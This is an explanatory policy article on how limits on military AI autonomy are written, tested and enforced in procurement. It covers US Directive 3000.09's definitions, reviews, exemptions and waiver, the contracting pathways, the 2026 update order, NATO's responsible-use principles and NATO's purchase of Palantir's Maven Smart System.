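# Capability ceilings in military AI procurement: how limits on autonomy are written, tested and enforced

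## What is a limit on autonomy, and how does a military buy AI?

A limit on autonomy is a written rule about how far a military system may act without a person. Armed forces put such rules into policy directives, technical specifications and purchase contracts. The rules cover weapons, and also the software that helps staff plan operations or choose targets. The best-known example is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which officials usually cite by its number, Directive 3000.09. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the January 2023 text as the latest version. (Since September 2025 the department has also used the name Department of War.)

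Most of these rules assume that a buyer knows what it is buying. That assumption is weaker for software with AI in it, because its makers keep changing it after the sale. There are also many such purchases. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, draws its defence cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities.

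### Three kinds of limit

A capability ceiling is a written upper limit on what a system is able to do. For example, the specification for an armed drone might require that the weapon be unable to fire without an operator's signal. Engineers might meet this requirement with a firing circuit that stays open until a coded message arrives. If the circuit works, operators cannot make the drone fire by itself, even if they want to.

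A use limit restricts what people may do with a system, regardless of what the system can do. For example, a drone that commanders may send only against vehicles can still hit a person standing in the road. Compliance depends on people's conduct, which is governed by commanders' orders, crew training, and the prospect of discipline or a contract dispute.

A process limit requires some step, such as a test or a signature, before anyone develops or fields a system. Directive 3000.09 contains one for certain autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Because officials are free to give that approval, a process limit does not by itself restrict what a system can do. The Congressional Research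 Service points out that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports.

The same words can express either a use limit or a capability ceiling. "Only against vehicles" is a use limit when it appears in an operator's orders. A buyer can turn it into a capability ceiling by requiring software that blocks the trigger whenever the camera shows anything other than a vehicle, but that ceiling is only as reliable as the software's ability to recognize vehicles. Conversely, if a manufacturer ships a drone with a fully autonomous mode and instructs crews in the manual to leave it off, "cannot fire without a signal" becomes a use limit, because the drone is able to fire without one.

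### A weapon with AI on board, and a model on a planner's screen

The XM-30, an infantry combat vehicle that the US Army is developing to run with a minimal crew, is an example of a weapon with AI on board. Under a project named Cyclops, the Army is buying computer vision, software that extracts information from images, to improve the vehicle's targeting. Army officials told GAO that they turned down one proposal to license the AI for around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The software has a narrow job on a known machine, and a specification can refer to physical things such as the gun, the sensors and the crew's controls.

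A general-purpose model has no such fixed job. A large language model, which generates text after training on enormous amounts of writing, can summarise intelligence reports, draft a plan or rank possible targets, depending on what the user types. The Air Force has run a chatbot built on such a model, NIPRGPT, for the whole department. In July 2025 the department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies to speed its adoption of advanced AI.

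A model inside planning or targeting software does not fire weapons itself. Directive 3000.09 excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so a planning tool can fall outside it even when its output shapes a strike. A capability ceiling for such a model would cover its connections, such as whether it can send orders to another system or only show text to a person. Many of the other limits have to be use limits, because a model's ability to rank targets is hard to separate from its ability to rank supply convoys.

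Some products lie between these cases. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency runs Maven, which uses machine learning and computer vision to pick out potential targets in imagery for people to assess. Maven is narrower than a chatbot but carries no weapon.

### Trained models, updates and tests

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the procedure that the computer follows. In machine learning, as the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains, developers show a model many examples and correct its wrong outputs, and the model learns a procedure from them. The trained model consists largely of numbers called parameters. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of them and a large language model billions. The parameters generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the task, so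 an inspector cannot read through them to find a rule against firing on a person.

Developers judge a trained model on a testing set, a portion of the data that should be representative of the whole. A buyer can learn from a good score how the model is likely to perform in situations that resemble that data, but much less about how it will perform in others. For example, Federal Emergency Management Agency officials told GAO that their model for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing between types of dwelling, and that they expected accuracy problems with images from regions absent from the training data.

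A frozen model is one whose parameters stay fixed after training. It can still become less reliable over time as conditions change, for example when an enemy repaints its trucks or snow covers the ground. Buyers call this loss of reliability model drift. An update is a deliberate change by the supplier to the model's parameters or the surrounding software. A model that keeps learning in the field can change without an update, because it adjusts its own parameters in response to the data it receives there. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) calls systems that keep changing in this way "Learning AI" and distinguishes them from "Learned AI".

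Official texts sometimes blur the distinction between models that learn in the field and frozen models, whose parameters stay the same even after years of processing new images. GAO, paraphrasing the definition in federal statute, describes AI systems as continuously learning from experience, which is true only of the first kind. The difference matters for approval because testers who examine a frozen model know that the fielded copy has the same parameters. After an update, they have a new version to examine, and somebody has to decide how much of the old evidence still counts. A model that learns in the field changes without a new release, so nothing prompts anyone to make that decision.

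The documents repeatedly refer to verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification fits its purpose. For the drone that needs an operator's signal to fire, verification would include trying to make it fire without one. Validation would test whether requiring the signal achieves its purpose, which it may not if operators have two seconds to look at a blurred picture before they press the button.

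Test and evaluation means running trials of a system and judging it by the results. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) divides the trials by purpose. In developmental testing, contractors and government staff look for design faults before initial production or deployment. In operational testing, the government examines whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions, before full-rate production or deployment. In live-fire testing, the government examines the survivability and lethality of systems configured for combat.

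### From requirement to update

The United States has six acquisition pathways, each with its own reviews and paperwork, and a program may combine them. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the most expensive programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, while the software pathway is designed to deliver code in short, repeated cycles. Most purchases still pass through the same stages, and a limit on autonomy can be introduced at each one.

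**Requirement.** A military service states what it needs. This is the earliest and cheapest stage at which to set a limit, because nobody has designed anything yet. Leaving requirements out caused problems for Maven. The Pentagon first funded it without well-defined or documented requirements, for the sake of speed, and officials later told GAO that they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables. They are now adding metrics and model performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts. A buyer would likewise be unable to hold a vendor to a limit that no one wrote down.

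This stage is changing. The Pentagon is abolishing the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, its process for validating requirements, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Axes JCIDS In New Memo Aimed At Accelerating Requirements Process*. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Acquisition Reform Legislative Summary*, the defence law for fiscal year 2026 creates a faster process that seeks solutions from industry instead of prescribing the system to build. GAO has long recommended that requirements evolve along with what developers demonstrate. These changes may well produce better software sooner, but they also mean that fewer limits will be fixed in a document from the start, and that someone has to carry each limit forward whenever the requirement changes.

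In the **solicitation**, the government invites offers. If it states a limit here, every bidder can design and price for it. Vendors sometimes add functions the buyer did not ask for, and the buyer will not have written limits for those. For example, the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, acquired maintenance-tracking software to which the vendor had added a chatbot without any defined requirement.

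At the **contract** stage, the parties set their terms, including what the supplier must let the government test. Shortcuts at this stage can limit the government's options later. For example, emergency-management officials who used an existing contract to save time found they could not require the vendor to do testing after the award.

During development, engineers turn the limit into a design feature, such as a switch, a block of code or a warning on a screen. If a weapon needs senior approval under Directive 3000.09, officials sign the first round of approvals before development formally begins. Developmental tests then show whether the design works while it is still fairly easy to change.

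At acceptance, the government decides whether the supplier has delivered what the contract describes. A limit on autonomy affects that decision if it comes with a test and both sides would recognise a failing result. White House guidance for federal agencies in general, which GAO summarises, recommends independent evaluation on data that the supplier cannot see and that resembles real conditions as closely as possible.

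**Fielding.** Units receive the system after the second round of signatures, if the directive requires one. The people who must follow the limits on use now learn them through training, doctrine and rules of engagement.

**Updates.** Officials on Project Linchpin, an Army effort to build shared AI infrastructure, told GAO that the traditional pattern of developing a system for five years and then maintaining it does not suit AI. Commercial developers revise their models continually, and a limit that held at acceptance may no longer hold after a revision. Directive 3000.09 requires the armed services to test changes made after initial operational testing. An autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms change so much that the original approval no longer covers them.

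### Contracts and suppliers

A standard federal contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most US government purchases. The government may pay a fixed price, which suits reasonably definite requirements, or reimburse the supplier's costs when the work is too uncertain to price. The regulation provides many of the contract's clauses as standard text, including those on accounting and auditing.

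An other transaction agreement is also a binding contract, but it lies outside that rulebook. The two sides start with what GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) calls a "blank sheet of paper" and negotiate most of the terms. The department may use these agreements for research, prototypes and production that follows a successful prototype. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that they are exempt from many rules on solicitation, competition and pricing, but not from rules on procurement ethics and national security. According to Bowne's *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2023), a standard solicitation starts from a requirement and detailed instructions, while one for an other transaction agreement starts from a statement of the problem.

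Congress first authorised these agreements in 1989, for a single defence research agency. The department committed $1.8 billion through them for prototypes and production in fiscal year 2016 and over $18 billion in fiscal year 2024. In March 2025 the Secretary of Defense made them the default for the software pathway. Because the parties negotiate the terms, a company can propose a limit on autonomy that no regulation contains, and the government can refuse it or insist on broader rights. Each side's remedies for a breach also depend on those terms.

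A limit may also have to carry over from one contract to another. GAO examined 18 weapon systems that used other transaction agreements for prototypes, and the plan for ten of them was to switch to standard contracts for production. A term negotiated for the prototype does not apply to production unless the new contract includes it.

The last distinction is who signs the contract with the government. The company that signs is the prime contractor, and it is responsible to the government for the whole product. Traditionally the primes have been defence firms, and Bowne notes that mergers and exits since the 1990s have cut the number in aerospace and defence from 51 to five. The strongest AI models come from outside these firms, mainly from companies that built them for commercial customers. Such a company can sign with the Pentagon directly, as the four did in July 2025. It can also license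 its model to a prime, which builds it into a targeting or planning product and sells that product to the government.

In a sale through a prime contractor, the government has a contract with the prime, and the prime has a separate licence from the AI company. A limit in the government's contract binds the AI company only if the prime repeats it in the licence. The AI company's restrictions on its customers likewise reach military users only if the prime passes them on. Where the model runs affects who can change it. If the prime installs a frozen copy on government computers, the copy stays the same until someone replaces it. If the AI company provides the model as a service from its own computers, it can install a new version there, and unless the contracts require notice, the prime and the government's testers may not know.

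## What does US Directive 3000.09 limit?

Directive 3000.09 mostly limits process. It bans no class of weapon and sets no maximum level of autonomy, but a few of its provisions concern what a weapon must be able to do.

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the first version in November 2012. Kathleen Hicks, who later held the same post, approved the 2023 revision, which kept the basic design. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the revision, had said beforehand that the fundamental approach "remains sound", according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He told reporters that the revision was partly meant to bring the department's AI policies into the directive (Breaking Defense, 2023).

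The directive binds the department's own organisations but not its suppliers. A company has to meet the directive's terms only if a military service has written them into a contract.

### Which systems the directive covers

In the 2023 text, the Department of Defense applies the rules to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons at every stage from design to use in combat. The force may be lethal or non-lethal, and it may be non-kinetic, as when a system jams a radar instead of hitting it. The text then excludes seven things:

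- cyber capabilities
- unarmed platforms
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator steers manually, for example by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- systems that are not weapon systems

Some of these exclusions are easy to explain, since an unguided bomb doesn't select a target and a person steers a wire-guided missile all the way. Others are policy choices. The directive excludes mines, although a mine resembles an autonomous weapon in that it goes off without an operator choosing the victim. It also excludes cyber capabilities. Horowitz said other policies already governed them and the department saw no need to add a requirement in the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

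The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which can leave a planning or targeting model outside its scope. The Department of Defense's 2012 list of exclusions did not include this one. The directive's tests and approvals still apply to the missile that carries out the strike if the missile is itself autonomous or semi-autonomous.

### What a weapon can do and what its users intend

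The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets by itself. This includes operator-supervised weapons, which can fire without an operator's approval, though the operator can override them.

A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, "is intended to only engage" targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. This definition depends on intention, so a weapon can fit both categories. For example, a drone whose software can find and attack tanks by itself is autonomous, but it is also semi-autonomous if the Army buys it to attack only tanks that an operator has marked.

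Under the directive's flow chart, most such cases depend on how the service intends to use the weapon. A weapon intended for use only as a semi-autonomous system needs no senior review, but one with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes does. A drone that leaves the factory with a fully autonomous mode would therefore seem to need review, even if the manual instructs crews to leave the mode off. It is less clear whether the drone needs review if the manufacturer removes the mode from the menu but leaves the underlying software in place.

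A weapon can be used with less autonomy than it is capable of, as Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones show. Noah Tan writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) that the Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself and that Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. By that account, crews operate a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

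A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire, and home in on them, as long as the operator keeps control over the selection of targets. The definition also covers "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target after launch. Because such a missile will home in on whatever its seeker picks out, its classification depends partly on crews launching it in a way that makes it likely that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view.

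Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous also depends on the phrase "specific target group". The directive gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example, and it excludes general classes of target and types such as a given model of tank. If an operator selects the tank company that a surveillance drone is watching at a bridge, a weapon that attacks those tanks can be semi-autonomous, but if the operator sends it after any tank of that model in the valley, the weapon is selecting its own targets. Tan describes the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and attacks enemy radars, as arguably autonomous, which fits the definition because "enemy radars" is a class.

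### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive's best-known rule requires both kinds of weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define the phrase, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that it has lacked a clear definition. According to Just Security, US diplomats explained in a 2016 statement at the United Nations that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates.

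US policy does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack, according to Horowitz (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which calls the common belief that it does a myth. A commander may exercise judgement earlier, for example by authorising a weapon to hunt for radars along one stretch of coast for half an hour. On a ship under missile attack, the crew may have time only to switch on the automatic defences and watch for mistakes. Either arrangement could satisfy the directive, depending on the weapon and on what reviewers consider appropriate.

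Some of the supporting requirements are more concrete. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The services must certify that they have trained operators to use the weapon with appropriate care. A tester can check each of these requirements, but the people who approve the weapon must still decide how much judgement is enough, because the test results do not show that.

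### The senior review

The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both rounds of approval. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the round before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the round before fielding. If any of the three officials in a round withholds approval, the service may not go ahead.

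For a major program, formal development begins at Milestone B, the decision point where the program leaves technology development. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review. A service can therefore research and experiment with an autonomous weapon before any senior official reviews it. The directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, however the service bought it. This includes a prototype sent to a unit for real operations but not one sent to an exercise.

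The officials verify different things in each round:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design has the features that commanders and operators need to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the system, its controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within bounds that match the commander's and operator's intentions | No separate check |
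| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon take it into account | No separate check |
| Failures and tampering | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Protections are in place, along with monitoring for changes in environment, data inputs and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests in realistic conditions | Tests have assessed the system in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
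| Training and controls | No separate check | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
| AI principles | Plans exist to comply with them | Deployment and use will comply with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The first round is mostly about designs and plans, and the second is mostly about results. No row contains a number, so officials have to decide what counts as realistic conditions or an adequate test. The directive ties the standard to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. In the glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, not driving the risk as low as possible by never engaging a target.

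The AI principles in the table date from 2020. One requires that AI have "explicit, well-defined uses" and that the department test it within those uses throughout its life. Another requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects with AI do not always closely follow the department's guidance on AI, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), an NPR story about a congressional watchdog report of October 2026.

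A working group supports the senior officials, with members from the policy, acquisition, research, testing, legal and AI offices and from the Joint Staff. It also advises a service on whether a weapon needs the review, but only when the service asks. Otherwise the service that wants the weapon makes the first decision about the weapon's category. Department guidance must require programs to document any decision that a weapon is exempt from the review, before formal development and again before fielding.

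### Exemptions and the waiver

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four categories from the senior review:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons**, as long as they have no mode in which the service intends them to work autonomously.
- **Defences for people.** These are operator-supervised autonomous weapons that protect a staffed installation or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft. The attack must be time-critical or a saturation attack, meaning one with too many incoming weapons for people to handle one by one. The targets must be materiel, which means equipment.
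- **Defences for uncrewed vehicles and vessels** on operations. These too must be operator-supervised and aimed at materiel.
- **Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons** against materiel. The Department of Defense gave some forms of electronic attack as an example in 2012.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was added in 2023 and is looser than the one for crewed vehicles, because the attack does not have to be time-critical or a saturation attack. A robot boat could therefore carry an autonomous gun to protect itself from an approaching vessel without senior review, as long as an operator supervised the gun. The vessel would presumably count as materiel even with a crew aboard.

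Weapons exempt from the senior review must still pass the ordinary acquisition approvals and follow the rules on testing and human judgement. A weapon outside the four exempt categories needs the senior review, but officials may approve it. For example, they could approve an autonomous weapon that selects and kills individual soldiers, which fits none of the exemptions.

Once a weapon is in service, its category limits how it may be used. Commanders must use the weapon in a way that fits its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. They must get the senior approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in ways that fall outside the exemptions. So the commander of a unit with Altius-type drones cannot let them choose their own targets without that approval, even if the software would allow it.

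The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole senior review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any of the under secretaries involved or the vice chairman. The directive does not define an urgent need or set how long a waiver lasts. A provision summarised in ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, would require the department to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days.

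In the 2012 text, the waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 text lacks that exception, but the practical difference may be small, because another paragraph requires the services to conduct legal reviews and the waiver does not cover it. The waiver also leaves the general rules on human judgement and testing in place, but it removes the senior officials' check that a service has followed those rules.

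### Bounds on time and area

One of the directive's general rules comes closest to a capability ceiling. Testing, training and doctrine must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a period, a geographic area and any other relevant constraints that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The 2023 revision added the geographic area to the 2012 version, which mentioned only time.

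Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, into an area ten kilometres on each side for 40 minutes. If it finds no target in that time, it has to break off or ask for instructions. If enemy jamming prevents it from asking, it has to break off. Engineers can build in this behaviour with a clock and a navigation system, and testers can try to make it fail.

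The rule has two weaknesses as a ceiling. First, the directive sets no maximum period or area, so a weapon could comply while hunting for a week across a whole sea if its commander intended that. Second, senior officials check the time and area bounds in the design before formal development, but the list for fielding has no separate item for them, so evidence that the finished weapon stops in time has to come from testing under the general requirements.

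The 2012 text also contained a design rule that was closer still to a true ceiling. Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms had to be designed so that, if they lost contact with their operator, they could not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. A tester could check this by cutting the link and showing the weapon a new target. The 2023 text has no equivalent sentence. A weapon intended to find new targets after losing contact would still not count as semi-autonomous, but that classification again depends on intention rather than design.

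### Human Rights Watch's criticism and the officials' case

Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, said the department was serious about having policies and processes in place, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of such weapons. It also said the 2023 text revises the 2012 policy without radically changing it.

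A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the directive is meant to ensure that the department can develop and field autonomous weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully if it needs them (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). The DoD ManTech website presents the senior review as an addition to the testing and oversight that every weapon receives.

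The two sides judge the directive against different aims. Human Rights Watch wants international law to rule some weapons out, which no internal approval process could do. The officials' case depends on how demanding the reviews are in practice, and outsiders have little means of checking that. The same spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, and outsiders cannot tell what share of proposals is turned down.

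### The 2026 order to update the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. He did so in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the national security agencies. The memorandum calls for an update consistent with a general policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while making sure that AI systems are reliable and controllable, but it does not specify what should change. That policy could justify a lighter review or a stricter one.

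A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warning of the risks of rapidly rewriting the directive (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the department would protect troops, allies and partners if it sped up fielding, compressed testing or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

The department does not appear to have published an update by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. It is unclear whether the work is late or officials have completed a revision without releasing it. The memorandum also called for a classified annex on sensitive matters within the same 90 days.

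The order did prompt a debate about what the directive should cover. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. They point out that the existing definition describes a function, selecting and engaging targets, regardless of what the system is made of. In their view, people wrongly apply it only to the drone or missile that delivers the force. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike performs the same function, and they expect it will soon do so without an operator in the loop.

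Their proposal would bring some planning and targeting software under the directive's tests and approvals, but how much is unclear. Their definition covers software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, which would exclude a program that recommends targets and waits for an officer to approve each one. But they also write that the directive should cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include that program and many others. The directive also takes its definition of "weapon system" from a separate department dictionary, so a revision would have to make clear that software alone can be one.

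Bondar and Mande want the United States to begin experimenting with autonomous weapons now, in its own training and exercises, because Russia is learning from their use in Ukraine.

Tan wants clearer terms but thinks the basic categories can stay. In his best example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then search the area for individual tanks thought to have belonged to the formation. If they may, the operator's selection of a "specific target group" has become close to a search for any tank. The rule on time and area does not resolve this, because the drones could stay within the permitted area and still attack tanks that nobody had selected.

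Part of Tan's criticism is weaker, because he suggests that the directive only implies that broad classes of target are too general for a semi-autonomous weapon, when the 2023 definition explicitly excludes them. He also paraphrases the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "can" only engage selected targets, but the actual wording is "intended to". This makes the category looser than his paraphrase suggests, which strengthens his general case for clearer terms.

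The two articles also give different accounts of Russia's V2U drone. Tan cites reports that it can find, select and attack targets without an operator. Bondar and Mande write that nobody has fielded this kind of full autonomy and that the V2U has come closest, but later in the paper they say Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Without an agreed test, even specialists find it hard to say which weapons are fully autonomous.

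Congress may settle some of these questions. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would write the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association. The department could then no longer remove the process by rewriting its directive. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds requirements that engineers could test. Operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or shut it down, fail-safe mechanisms must allow manual control, and the system must record how it selected targets. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It contains one outright prohibition, of a kind the directive lacks, on using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

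## What do NATO and European rules ask of a buyer?

NATO asks its members to follow six broad principles when they develop or use military AI. None sets a maximum level of autonomy, and each government decides how to apply them to its own purchases. The United Kingdom and the European Union have rules with more force, but the British rules mostly concern process, and the EU rules apply only to projects that receive EU money.

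### NATO's six principles

NATO's defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. In it, NATO and its members commit to keeping their AI applications in line with six "Principles of Responsible Use" throughout their life cycle. The principles apply to all types of AI, so they cover the planning and targeting software that US Directive 3000.09 can leave out.

| Principle | What it asks for | Kind of limit | Could a tester check it? |
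|---|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Development and use in line with national and international law | Use limit | Not alone, because lawyers have to interpret the results |
| Responsibility and accountability | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Use limit and process limit | An auditor can check that a named person is responsible, but "appropriate" has no measure |
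| Explainability and traceability | AI that people can understand to an appropriate degree, with ways to review and validate it | Mostly a process limit | A tester can check the records, but not how much understanding is enough |
| Reliability | Explicit, well-defined use cases, and testing within them for the system's whole life | Use limit and process limit | Yes, once the buyer has defined the uses and set a pass mark |
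| Governability | Use as intended, human-machine interaction, and the ability to detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate the system | Use limit and design requirement | Partly: a tester can provoke a fault and try to shut the system down |
| Bias mitigation | Active steps to minimise unintended bias in systems and data | Process limit | A tester can compare error rates, but the principle sets no acceptable gap |

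Governability comes closest to a capability ceiling, but it mainly requires that people be able to stop a system and doesn't restrict what the system can do before then. A drone that chose its own targets across a whole province could meet the shutdown requirement as long as an operator could call it back.

The reliability principle could limit a system more tightly if the buyer describes the use precisely. If a ministry buys software for "finding armoured vehicles in daylight images of open country", testers know which conditions to sample, and using the software on images of a city at night falls outside the approved purpose. A description as broad as "decision support" would rule out almost no uses.

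General-purpose models make this harder. NATO's leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy in July 2024, after chatbots had spread widely. At the time the alliance released only a summary with few details, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024). In it, NATO keeps the six principles and calls it vital to adopt technologies such as generative AI as soon as possible, where applicable. NATO also distinguishes narrow AI, designed for specific tasks, from multi-purpose frontier models, but does not explain there how a buyer should write "explicit, well-defined use cases" for a frontier model.

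"Principles are nice, but they need to be verifiable as well," David van Weel, then NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges, said in December 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He described a network of test centres alongside universities where allies could check AI against common protocols. In the 2024 summary, NATO still listed a better understanding of available testers, safety bodies and certification services among its needs. It planned to use that understanding to develop recommended practices for testing and certification.

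### From a principle to a purchase

Allies buy most of their military AI nationally. NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025) acknowledges that they carry out capability development "almost entirely" at national level. The 2021 strategy offers the principles as a baseline, notes that some allies already have their own, and does not change existing national and international obligations. A supplier therefore has to meet a NATO principle only if a government puts it into law, policy or a contract. For example, a ministry buying a loitering munition could turn governability into a requirement that the munition break off its attack within two seconds of an abort signal.

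NATO also buys systems for its own commands and agencies, which it calls the NATO Enterprise. The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) handles purchases of digital systems. NATO has more control over what it buys for itself, and in the 2021 strategy it promises "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before it deploys AI.

In October 2022 ministers set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to turn the principles into practical tools. Each member nominates one person from government, academia, industry or civil society. In the board's founding text, NATO requires the leaders of its own AI projects to complete periodic self-assessments against the principles, and directs the board to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. Members can choose whether to adopt the board's tools, but NATO's own bodies must comply with the standard "once issued". In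 the same text, NATO warns the board not to raise unnecessary barriers to rapid adoption.

NATO planned a process standard, so a certificate would mainly show that developers had followed the right steps. For instance, it might show that a team had documented its training data and assessed the risks, but not how often the finished model mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. The board first met on 7 February 2023, and NATO (2023) expected it to complete the standard, with quality controls and "concrete checks and balances", by the end of that year.

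NATO does not appear to have issued the standard, nearly three years after that deadline. The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (updated 30 November 2026) lists the start of the work in February 2023 but no completion. Gustave (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Military Operations Research*, a presentation from NATO's military headquarters, lists a "Certification Standards Framework" without giving its status. The board may have produced internal drafts or tools, but a buyer has no public NATO certificate to ask for. If NATO has not issued the standard, its own bodies do not yet have a duty to comply with it.

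Meanwhile, NATO is pressing its members to buy faster. Under the 2025 action plan, they aim in most cases to integrate a new product within 24 months of identifying a need. Testing and integration should generally take no more than 12 of those months. The plan encourages members to accept more "acquisition and procedural risks" and to give suppliers a problem to solve instead of a fixed list of requirements. Under the plan, adoption will still follow the six principles, but with looser requirements there is a risk, as in the United States, that nobody writes down the limits at the start.

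The plan also introduces NATO Innovation Badges for products that have passed through trials or test centres. These could help buyers compare evidence, but NATO describes them as marks of maturity and readiness, so a badge would not necessarily show that a product meets the principles.

NATO's digital strategy of January 2026 puts the principles in weaker terms, calling for NATO's digital services to promote and accelerate the use of AI "with consideration for" them (NATO, 2026). The strategy is advisory for members in their own activities but mandatory when they join the shared networks for NATO-led operations. NATO can evidently set binding conditions when allied systems have to work together, but on AI it requires only that members consider the principles.

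### The Maven Smart System

NATO's largest known AI purchase shows how much of this is made public. On 25 March 2025, NCIA completed a deal with the US company Palantir for a NATO version of its Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources for commanders and staff. The system is related to the US Maven program. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the NATO version supports intelligence fusion, targeting, planning and faster decisions, and uses several kinds of AI, including large language models.

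NATO bought Palantir's Maven system six months after outlining the requirement. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025) called that "insane by defence standards", since buying, certifying and deploying software typically takes years. NATO did not disclose the contract's value, according to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025).

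Rozouvan (2025) reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the allies agreed to buy from Palantir without a competition. A representative of NATO's military headquarters told her that nine member nations were already using Maven in real-world operations. Another official said NATO would demonstrate the system at its 2025 interoperability exercise but, for technical reasons, would not officially test it there alongside other systems.

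In June 2026 NATO's Maven Smart System (MSS) reached full operational capability. NCIA confirmed that it met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which uses it, and NATO's security board accredited it for the classified network. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the project, said this gave "full authorization to operate NATO MSS for everything", including missions, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026).

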